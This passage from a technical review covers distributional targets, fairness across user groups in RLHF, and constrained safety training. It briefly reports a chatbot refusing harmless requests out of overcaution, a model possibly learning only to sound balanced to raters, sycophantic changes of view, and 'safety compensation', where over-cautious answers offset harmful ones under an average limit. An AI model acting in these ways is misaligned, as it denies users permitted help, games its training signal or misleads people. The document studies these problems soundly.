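This combines the moving reward for balance described earlier with a KL penalty. In the 20% example, reducing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share of women under the best policy from 44% to 49.3%.

Smith and colleagues tested both on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, which wrote short children's stories about characters with various professions. When a story began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", the lawyer was a woman only 18% of the time. Smith and colleagues required a balance for each profession separately. They scored a male character −1, a female character 1 and a character of unclear gender 0, and set the target average for every profession to 0. (A model that never revealed anyone's gender would also meet this target, but it would be far from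 the original model.)

The reward loss left slightly less imbalance than Khalifa and colleagues' method, at the same distance from the original model. The relax loss left less than a third as much imbalance as that method but moved the model further from the original. Smith and colleagues saw no decline in quality in the sample stories they examined. Of six professions they had left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced, so a developer can't assume that a balance learned for some requests will carry over to others.

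In simulations with simpler models, the reward loss became unusable with more than about 30 simultaneous targets, because the sample often contained no combination of texts that could meet them all. The relax loss still removed most of the error with 1,000 targets. Both losses worked less well on rare outcomes. When the goal was to halve an outcome's frequency, they removed 80% to 90% of the error if the outcome started at one in a hundred, but only about half if it started at one in a thousand.

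### Can a model toss a coin?

A model that can't see other conversations can match a target proportion only by randomising. Ordinary decoding already picks tokens at random, so the model only has to assign the right probabilities, but chat models are bad at this. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, asked three models of the time for a random number from 1 to 10. Two of them chose 5 more than 60% of the time, and none of the three produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts.

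They corrected this with supervised training, which shows the model the valid answers and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each, weighted by how often that answer should occur. For a fair coin, the loss is:

loss = −½ × log(probability of heads) − ½ × log(probability of tails)

This is lowest only when both probabilities are one half. After training, the models chose numbers almost uniformly. Models trained on five kinds of random choice, such as names, dates and fruits, also became more varied on a sixth kind that they were not trained on.

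In a more realistic test, Llama-2 wrote 1,000 biographies of fictional people, and 966 of them were about women. Training on unrelated random choices reduced this to 762. After training on 210 short lists of personal details, with gender roughly balanced, the model wrote about 487 women, 478 men and 34 non-binary people. Llama-2's original bias is the reverse of GPT-2's, so a correction designed for one model could increase the bias in another.

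#### Knowing the odds without following them

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that a model can understand a requested distribution and still fail to match it. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could usually describe the distribution it had been asked to sample from. But when the prompt specified a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Even choosing the best temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities) separately for each target removed only 19% of the error.

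Arabi and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group average. If the reward is a single score for how well the whole group matches the target, every answer gets the same reward, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing. Dividing the answers into four groups and comparing the groups' scores gave the model a signal, but it did not lower the typical error on most of the training targets. What worked was to give each answer its own credit:

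credit = 2 × (target share of this outcome − its share among the other answers)

Suppose four of 16 stories are about women and the target is one half. For each story about a woman, three of the other 15 are also about women, so its credit is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. Each story about a man gets about −0.47. On average, before GRPO subtracts the group's mean, this credit pushes the model directly towards the target. The credit is a moving reward that uses only the current group to estimate how common each outcome is.

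After about an hour of training on one GPU, the probability of heads for the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. On kinds of distribution absent from the training data, the typical error fell by 36%. Supervised training on the same targets reduced that error by 31%, but the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 51% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues, using larger models and different tests, had found no substantial loss of general ability from supervised training, so this damage may not be inevitable.

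These results suggest a reason why asking a model for balance is unreliable. Before training Gemma, Smith and colleagues told it to choose male and female characters with equal probability, but a substantial imbalance remained.

### Who sets the target, and for what?

Researchers have to choose the target proportion themselves. Smith and colleagues chose an even split between women and men for lawyers, although women made up 41% of US lawyers in 2024. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a random first name, the target could have been to choose every name equally often or to match the frequencies among recent births. They used the birth frequencies for comparison.

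The level of the target matters as much as the number. Suppose a model writes equally often about engineers, 10% of whom are women, and teachers, 30% of whom are women. Women make up 20% of the total, so a factor of 4 gives an even split overall:

| Profession | Share of biographies before | Women before | Share of biographies after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 10% | 41% | 31% |
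| Teachers | 50% | 30% | 59% | 63% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 100% | 50% |

The overall gender split is balanced, but the split within each profession is not. As a side effect, the model also writes about teachers more often than before, because rewarding it for writing about women also rewards whatever tends to appear with them. Separate gender targets for each profession would fix the imbalance within professions, and an extra target for each profession's share would prevent the shift towards teachers. That shift does not occur if users choose the profession in their prompts.

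#### Google's pause in February 2024

Some requests should not have a target proportion. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog, because its users come from all over the world. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for a white veterinarian or for people in a particular historical setting. Some of the resulting images were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan also described a separate fault, in which the model became too cautious and refused harmless requests.

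Google's account does not describe the tuning method, but exponential tilting shows how such errors could arise. Suppose a generator asked for a white veterinarian draws someone of another race 1% of the time. If a developer applies a factor of 4 to every request to show a wider range of people, this error rises to about 4%, and with the factor of 12.5 that the GPT-2 biographies needed, it rises to about 11%. The developer therefore has to restrict the target to requests that leave race open, and somebody has to decide which those are. A test of only the overall mix of people would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong images would count towards the target.

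### Should answers match the spread of human opinion?

For contested questions, one possible target is what people themselves think. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could reflect disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.)
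- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes on a particular perspective when asked to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Distributional pluralism is an objective for a model's whole distribution of answers, whereas the other two kinds of pluralism can be checked one answer at a time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating or studying a population, for example to test a survey before paying people to answer it. They consider it unsuitable where a developer needs tight control, as in customer support.

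They also found that standard training moves models away from this goal. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare models' answers with survey responses. For Americans' opinions, the distance rose after alignment training from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. Those models are now old, but *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In all ten comparisons of Gemma and Qwen models, the version trained to follow instructions was worse calibrated than the original.

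#### Recent attempts

Models seem to describe public opinion more accurately than they reproduce it in their answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that when a model writes out the percentages it expects for a group, they are closer to real opinion than the probabilities with which it picks an answer, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. The model had a similar problem with the coin, whose odds it could describe but not reproduce, and the same training helps here. Arabi and colleagues trained their model on country-level opinion data and draws from an urn. This removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts that stated the percentages, and 56% to 69% on prompts where the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points.

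*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used supervised training to make a one-billion-parameter model match US survey results on politics, religion and culture. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance from the real answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that accounts for how far apart the answer options are. Transfer to a new topic depended on how closely it was related to the training topics. Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and it lost some of its ability to write creatively. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that needs no survey data for training. A model generates personas and their perspectives before it estimates a group's opinions. The paper reports distances 8% to 26% smaller than those of an earlier method that also works without such data.

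#### Objections

A model that matches a population repeats its errors and prejudices in proportion, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, although a developer could first exclude unreasonable answers. The developer must also choose a population, and a general chatbot has no obvious one. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the opinions that surveys record and that opinions change over time, so a model can look neutral while preserving the injustices of a particular moment. The target is also only an estimate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that varied answers may reflect a model's confusion instead of real disagreement, and that a model should give nearly uniform answers when nearly everyone agrees.

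A more basic objection is that someone who asks a contested question once gets only one side's answer, and may never learn that the model gives other people the opposite one. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism is about how a model behaves within a conversation. The model should keep disagreement visible, hold to its view under pressure, and let the user see whether it has changed its mind because of a reason or just to please them. Matching a target proportion exactly doesn't ensure that a model does any of this.

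In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) test an alternative target, defining a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. They note that researchers who compare models with opinion surveys do not claim that the spread of human opinion is neutral. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The type of answer that won most often gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side.

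A model can meet this target without randomising. Each answer gets an approval rating from each side, so a developer could use the lower rating as a per-episode reward. Stray and colleagues evaluated existing models rather than training one this way, so it is untested whether a model would learn to balance the arguments or only to sound balanced to raters.

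## How can fairness across users be made a training objective?

People on both sides of a political issue can rate the same answer, but most conversations involve only one user. Suppose a chatbot serves two groups of equal size, A and B, and each conversation gets a score from 0 to 10 for how much it helped. One version averages 9 for group A and 3 for group B, and another averages 5.5 for both. The first version has the higher overall average (6 compared with 5.5), so ordinary training favours it. A developer who cares most about the worse-served group would prefer the second. A single conversation can't show which version is fairer, because it contains no information about how well the other group is served.

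To train for such a preference, the developer first has to state it as a welfare function, a formula that turns the benefits to several people or groups into one number.

### Four welfare functions

- **Utilitarian** welfare is the average benefit. *The Sign Estimator* treats this as the target of RLHF and defends it by appeal to widely accepted axioms (*The Sign Estimator* (2025) is a paper on users with differing preferences).
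- **Max-min** welfare, also called egalitarian, is the benefit of the worst-off group.
- **Nash** welfare is the product of the benefits. Raising one group from 3 to 4 counts as much as raising another from 9 to 12, since both multiply the product by 4/3.
- **Generalised Gini** welfare sorts the benefits from lowest to highest, multiplies them by weights that get smaller along the list, and adds the results.

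The table applies them to the two versions of the chatbot, with Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The last column shows how much a small improvement for group B is worth relative to the same improvement for group A when the scores are 9 and 3.

| Welfare function | Scores of 9 and 3 | Scores of 5.5 and 5.5 | Value of improving B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5.5 | The same |
| Max-min | 3 | 5.5 | Only B counts |
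| Nash | 27 | 30.25 | 3 times as much |
| Generalised Gini | 5 | 5.5 | Twice as much |

The Gini result depends on the weights. If the worse-off group's weight were below 7/12, or about 58%, 9 and 3 would score higher.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) lists three properties that a fair welfare function should have. It should rise when some groups gain and none lose, ignore which group is which, and rise when benefit moves from a better-off group to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. The utilitarian average lacks the third property. Max-min welfare lacks the strict form of the first, because if the worst-off group's benefit is 3, welfare stays at 3 when group A rises from 9 to 10. Generalised Gini welfare has all three properties, and so does Nash welfare when every benefit is positive.

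All four functions rank 9 and 3 above 2 and 2. A developer who only minimised the gap between groups would choose 2 and 2, which is worse for both groups.

### Averaging before or after

A developer can average each group's scores across episodes and then apply the welfare function, or apply the function to each episode's scores and then average the results. The two methods can give different results when an episode includes both groups. Suppose a tutoring program teaches one pupil from each group in every session and tosses a coin to decide which pupil gets a score of 9 and which gets 3. Under the max-min function, welfare is the lower score, which is 3 in every session, so the *expected welfare* is 3. But each group averages 6, so the *welfare of the expected scores* is 6.

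Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only the welfare of the expected scores can guarantee fair treatment. This measure guarantees equal prospects, the value behind Diamond's objection, but a pupil who attends only one session may still get 3. Expected welfare concerns results instead, and a per-episode reward can express it here because each session's record contains both scores.

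If each conversation has one user, its record contains only one score. A per-episode reward can still be a concave function of that score, so it can express any welfare function that sums such a function over individuals. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the score, and every user in a group gets that group's average score. The version that scores 9 for one group and 3 for the other then has an average reward of 1.65, while the version that scores 5.5 for both has 1.70, so the reward favours equality. A square root is less concave and gives the 9-and-3 version the higher average reward, 2.37 compared with 2.35.

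These rewards penalise differences between conversations, even when those differences are unrelated to group. Suppose a third version gives every user in both groups a score of 10 half the time and 1 otherwise. Both groups average 5.5, but the average logarithm is only 1.15, so the reward ranks this version below the one with scores of 9 and 3. That ranking suits a developer who wants to avoid terrible answers, but not one who is concerned about the gap between groups.

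No per-episode reward can express the max-min, Gini or Nash welfare of the group averages, because a mixture of two versions of the chatbot can't have a higher average reward than both of them. Suppose one version scores 9 for group A and 3 for group B, and another scores 3 for group A and 9 for group B. Assigning each user to one of the two with equal probability gives both groups an average of 6. This is better than either version alone on all three measures, raising max-min welfare from 3 to 6, Gini welfare from 5 to 6, and Nash welfare from 27 to 36.

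Fixed weights for the groups do not remove the problem. Siddique, Li and Cao prove that policies with the best Gini welfare are also optimal for some fixed weighting of the objectives. But in this example those weights are equal, and the random assignment ties with both unequal versions, so the reward does not favor the fair policy over them.

A reward that changes during training can single it out. The algorithm multiplies each conversation's score by the relative value in the table's last column and recalculates that value as the averages change. Under Nash welfare, group B's conversations count three times as much as group A's when the averages are 9 and 3, twice as much at 8 and 4, and equally when the averages are equal. Under max-min welfare, all the weight goes to the group with the lower average and switches whenever the groups change places, so large training steps can overshoot.

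### Worse answers, or one answer for people who disagree

Unfairness between users has two sources that call for different remedies. The first is that less fluent writers want the same correct, useful answers as fluent writers but get slightly worse ones. Giving their conversations more weight in training pushes the model to improve those answers, and neither group's answers have to get worse if the model is capable enough to help both.

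In other cases people send the same message and want different answers. Suppose three answers are possible:

| Answer | Benefit to group A | Benefit to group B |
|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

The model's behaviour depends on whether training takes the lower benefit before or after averaging. If the reward for each answer is the lower of its benefits to the two groups, the model learns to give the compromise, worth 4 to everyone. If training maximises the lower of the two group averages, the model learns to choose between the two favourites at random, which gives each group 5 on average and each person either 10 or 0. If the chatbot knows which group the user belongs to, it can give each user their group's favourite, worth 10.

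### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an early and influential method for people who disagree. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, so the model learns a blend of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to a group has a lower limit, which rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Their method keeps the groups apart:

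1. Annotators compare answers, and the developers record who made each comparison. The developers choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices.
3. Each reward model trains again on its own group's comparisons. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups settle.
4. The language model writes answers, every reward model scores them, and the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average.
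5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the language model on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

This is a moving reward that averages before it takes the minimum. One weakness is that step 4 compares scores from separately trained reward models. Comparisons between answers show only differences in reward, so adding 1 to every score from one group's model would leave its fit to the data unchanged but could change which group looks worst off. Developers therefore need a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the reference model. Even then, the size of one point may differ between groups.

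The first test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B and training data from 60 users simulated by GPT-4, split evenly between two groups with opposing tastes. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all 60 correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models while varying the relative sizes of the groups. As the ratio of the larger group to the smaller went from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70.4% to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

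For one pair of tastes, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standard and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, with a 10:1 ratio between the groups in the training data, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. But the MaxMin training data had equal groups, so a better comparison is the single-reward model with a 1:1 ratio, which won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. For another pair of tastes, the advantage was only about one or two points. The test had 50 prompts, so chance could move a win rate by several points.

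### Smaller groups and gentler weights

A separate reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, so a group that supplies 2% of 10,000 comparisons gives its model only 200. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. They found that under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority does about as well as the majority only once its share reaches roughly 20%, which was its share in the original experiment.

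SharedRep-RLHF uses what groups of users have in common. For example, people who like short answers and people who like long ones both tend to prefer correct answers to wrong ones. The method trains one shared layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and learns only a small set of weights for each group. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and short dialogues, it improved the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%, with the clearest benefit for small minorities. The proofs assume that developers know each annotator's group and that rewards are a linear function of known features.

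Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, object to another feature of MaxMin-RLHF. Each update serves only the worst-off group and discards what the other groups' rewards could have taught the model. APPA gives every group some weight and adjusts the weights during training:

1. The model writes answers, and every group scores them between 0 and 1. The groups keep their preference data private and send back only the scores.
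2. The algorithm updates each group's running record, which is 0.8 times the old record plus 0.2 times the latest average score.
3. It gives each group a weight proportional to exp((1 − record)/0.1). If two groups have records of 0.7 and 0.8, their weights are about 73% and 27%.
4. It combines the groups' scores for each answer using these weights, unless the scores are already almost equal, in which case it takes a plain average.

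With scores this small, the combining formula behaves almost like a weighted average, even though it contains exponentials and a logarithm. The extra help for badly served groups therefore comes from the changing weights.

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The models predicted how groups answer survey questions, either as percentages or as a ranking of the options. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. APPA raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, and in most settings it had a higher overall average than training on the minimum. But when the smallest model predicted percentages for US groups, training on the minimum gave a higher average (0.823) than APPA (0.780). The scores measured agreement with another model's predictions of each group's opinions, and no people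 judged the answers. It is unknown whether the method would help with open-ended writing.

### Fairness inside the reward model

A developer can also intervene earlier, while training the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FARO, which limits how much the reward model's average confidence in the human-preferred answer may differ between demographic groups. One variant compares only people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational chatbot. During training, a penalty keeps growing while the difference exceeds the limit (the next section explains how such constraints work).

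Choi and colleagues trained reward models based on three small language models, using human comparisons labelled with demographic details. They tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. With the most effective variant for each model, the bias score on questions without enough information to answer fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.0 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 8.0 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on these questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi.

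In these tests the reward model picked the answer, and in another test it chose the best of ten drafts. Choi and colleagues offer a proof that fairness carries over from the reward model to a language model trained on it, but the benchmarks do not test this. The goal is also narrower than giving all users equally good help. A reward model can be equally good at picking the better of two answers for fluent and less fluent writers, even if both answers to the less fluent writers are poor. Once trained, the reward model is an ordinary per-episode reward and has the same limits as any other.

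#### Averaging preferences that contradict each other

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested separate reward models on a much smaller scale. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. Each group preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and its raters followed that preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Gopinadh and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the raters into three clusters, and trained a simple reward model for each cluster and one for all the raters together.

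| Accuracy of the reward model | One model for everyone | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| First group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets a majority dominate, but their experiment can't show an effect of group size because all three groups, including the second, which they label the majority, were the same size. The single model was also less accurate than a coin toss, which suggests it learned almost nothing useful from contradictory data. With separate models, the second group became the worst served.

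The test set contained a quarter of the raters, or about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The overall gain of 21 points is too large to be due to chance, but the 6.3-point reduction in the gap could be. The study did not train a language model on any of these rewards.

### How well does RLHF serve a varied population on average?

All these methods try to improve on utilitarian welfare, which assumes that standard RLHF at least maximizes it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine that assumption in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give users to the average benefit the method's policy gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get only half of the benefit that was possible.

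In this model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and usually chooses the answer they value more. The parameter *k* measures how reliably they do so. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 73% of the time if *k* is 1, and 99.3% of the time if *k* is 5.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose *k* is 5, and a fifth of users value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0. The rest value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. The minority almost always chooses X, while the majority chooses Y only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Each answer wins half the comparisons, although X is worth 0.20 to the average user and Y only 0.08. If the values of X and Y were swapped, the comparisons would look the same, so no method that uses one comparison per user can tell which answer is better.

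Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *k*/2 when *k* is large (the exact figure for a *k* of 5 is 2.53). The results for two methods are:

| Method | Free to move any distance from the reference model | Limited to a maximum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About *k*/2 | About *k*/2 |
| RLHF | Between about *k* and *k*²/4 | Exponential in *k* in some cases |

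Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against every other permitted policy. It does this without fitting a reward model. The method and Nash welfare are both named after the mathematician John Nash but are otherwise unrelated.

An example with three answers, X, Y and Z, shows how the exponential loss arises. Suppose *k* is 5, and 97% of users value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value only Y, at 1. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z only 3.2% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer Y. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X. If the reference model almost never writes Z, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, the trained model will write Y rather than X, even though Y is worth 0.03 to the average user and X is worth 0.19.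 In a similar example where *k* is 10, the better answer is worth about 500 times as much as the one the model writes.

#### "A decent utilitarian aligner"

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that this exponential loss is not a basic property of RLHF. In the example, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. Oko and colleagues prove that if the compared answers come from the same distribution as the reference model's answers, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion proportional to *k*, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

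If the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as *k* times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. That logarithm is 4.6 for an answer that is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference model's output, and 9.2 for one that is 10,000 times as common. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

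The two papers, which share Nika Haghtalab as an author, conflict less than their titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues had pointed out that their example depends on a mismatch and left the matching case open. In practice, the source of the comparisons matters. A developer who asks annotators to compare the reference model's own answers is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may not be.

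Neither result is about fairness between users. In the earlier 60–40 example, always giving the majority's answer maximizes the average benefit if everyone cares equally.

### Who belongs to which group?

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning from the whole population to every group on a list. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, because a developer can train a separate policy for each. But someone who is a woman, a parent and a coffee expert belongs to three groups and can receive only one answer at a time. Six overlapping groups can produce 64 combinations, many with hardly any members.

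Their method, GLHF, keeps one specialist policy per group. Each comparison a user makes updates the specialists for all of that user's groups, and the user receives answers from a weighted mixture of those specialists. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person and six groups. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which trains on the whole population's preferences, left the worst-served group worse off than no training. In a second test, a language model played 16 different characters and rated six answers to why the sky is blue as each of them. The figures were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

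Both tests involved choosing from a short, fixed list, and neither trained a language model. GLHF also compares how well each group is served with the best that a single policy could do for that group, not with how well other groups are served, so a group that dislikes every available answer can have a distortion of 1 and still be badly served.

#### Unknown membership

GLHF needs each user's group label, both in training and when it answers that user. FARO needs demographic labels for its training data. MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from annotators' choices, but it needs several comparisons from each annotator, and the developer must guess how many groups there are. The inference can also be inaccurate. In the experiment by Gopinadh and colleagues, the clusters only partly matched the true groups, even though the simulated raters had simple and fairly consistent tastes.

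A chatbot often has little information about a new user, and guessing someone's race or religion from their messages creates a privacy problem. The groups a developer can identify may also be the wrong ones to compare. For example, equal averages for men and women don't show how well the model serves people who write in a second language.

#### Small groups

A group's average is less certain when it comes from fewer conversations, and max-min training is especially sensitive to this because it focuses on the lowest average. Suppose a model serves 20 groups equally well, with a true average of 0.7, and each group's average is measured on a sample with a typical error of 0.04. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.63, so training will prioritize that group even though the model serves it as well as the others. Larger samples reduce this problem, but they take longer to collect for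 rare groups. In GLHF's guarantee, the error for a group depends mainly on how many comparisons come from that group. If a group makes up 1% of users, reaching a given accuracy for it therefore requires a total data set about 100 times as large as reaching the same accuracy for the whole population.

#### Losses for the majority

Max-min welfare accepts any loss to a better-off group in return for any gain to the worst-off one. It ranks group averages of 3.1 and 3.1 above 9 and 3, even if 99% of users are in the first group and their average falls by almost six points. Nash welfare and Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would both rank 9 and 3 higher. If these functions give equal weight to a group with 90% of users and a group with 10%, each member of the smaller group counts nine times as much as each member of the larger one. A developer who wants people to count equally has to include group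 sizes in the formula.

In the published experiments, the majority lost little. MaxMin-RLHF's win rates for the larger group were within about three points of those from single-reward training, and sometimes higher. But the groups' preferences did not really conflict in the film-review test, and the other tests are too small to rule out a modest loss. If one group wants 30-word answers and another wants 90-word answers, no single answer can fully satisfy both, and the choice of welfare function determines who is disappointed.

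## Can constraints prevent repeated harm to one group?

A welfare function trades one group's benefit against another's. A developer who does not want to trade certain harms can limit them instead, for example by allowing dangerous medical advice in at most 1% of answers, and then look for the most helpful model that stays within that limit. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the average reward while keeping the average of another score, called the cost, below a limit. With this kind of limit, called an expected constraint, a developer can cap a behaviour at 1% of answers and treat all lower rates as equally acceptable, which no per-episode reward can express.

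### A price on harm

The usual method charges the model a price for harm, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts the price during training:

score of an answer = reward − multiplier × cost

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit, and it falls, though never below zero, while the model is safely within it. Between adjustments the multiplier is fixed, so the model trains on an ordinary per-episode reward. The score depends on the model's other answers only through the multiplier, which makes this a moving reward.

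Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a medicine in full, which earns a reward of 1 but causes harm 5% of the time, or refer the user to a pharmacist, which earns 0 and never causes harm. If at most 1% of responses may cause harm, the most helpful policy has to choose at random, giving a full answer 20% of the time and a referral otherwise, since 20% of 5% is 1%.

A full answer scores 1 − 0.05 × multiplier on average. This is positive at a multiplier of 19, so the best policy always answers in full, and negative at 21, so the best policy never does. At exactly 20 the two options tie and any mix of them scores the same, so the multiplier alone cannot train the model to answer in full 20% of the time. Adding a KL penalty removes the tie. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that answers in full half the time, a multiplier of about 22.8 gives a single best policy, which answers in full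 20% of the time.

Real questions differ in risk. A model could answer the safer ones in full and refer the riskier ones, so it would need to randomise only for borderline questions.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because an answer to "How to become a serial killer" can be helpful but very harmful. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

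Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the safety judgments. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but standard reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this for every possible answer, so they required only that the average cost stay below a limit.

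They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. From the second round on, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their test prompts, many of which were about dangerous subjects. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original.

Dai and colleagues also tested seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100 in place of the changing one. All seven gave a worse balance of helpfulness and safety. In theory, a fixed multiplier with the right value has the same best policy under a KL penalty, so the advantage of the changing multiplier probably came from finding a suitable value automatically and adjusting it as the model improved. A finer search over fixed values might have narrowed the gap.

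### Safety compensation

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give harmful answers. Suppose the limit is zero and a positive score means an answer is harmful. If 90 answers score −1 and 10 score +5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit although a tenth of its answers are harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Making harmless answers even more cautious lowers the average, which leaves room for harmful ones.

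Their remedy, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

rectified cost = max(cost, 0)

In the example, the average rectified cost is 0.5, and the model fails. The average can be zero only if the model never gives a harmful answer, so a very cautious answer can no longer offset a harmful one. During training, harmless answers are judged only on helpfulness, while harmful ones are also penalised. Because a rectified cost is never negative, the weight on that penalty never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

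They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Share of safe answers | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, by the cost model | 43.99% | 90.58% | 96.08% |
| Alpaca-7B, by GPT-4 | 23.74% | 51.16% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, by the cost model | 41.59% | 76.74% | 91.46% |
| Llama3.2-3B, by GPT-4 | 21.98% | 45.91% | 68.60% |

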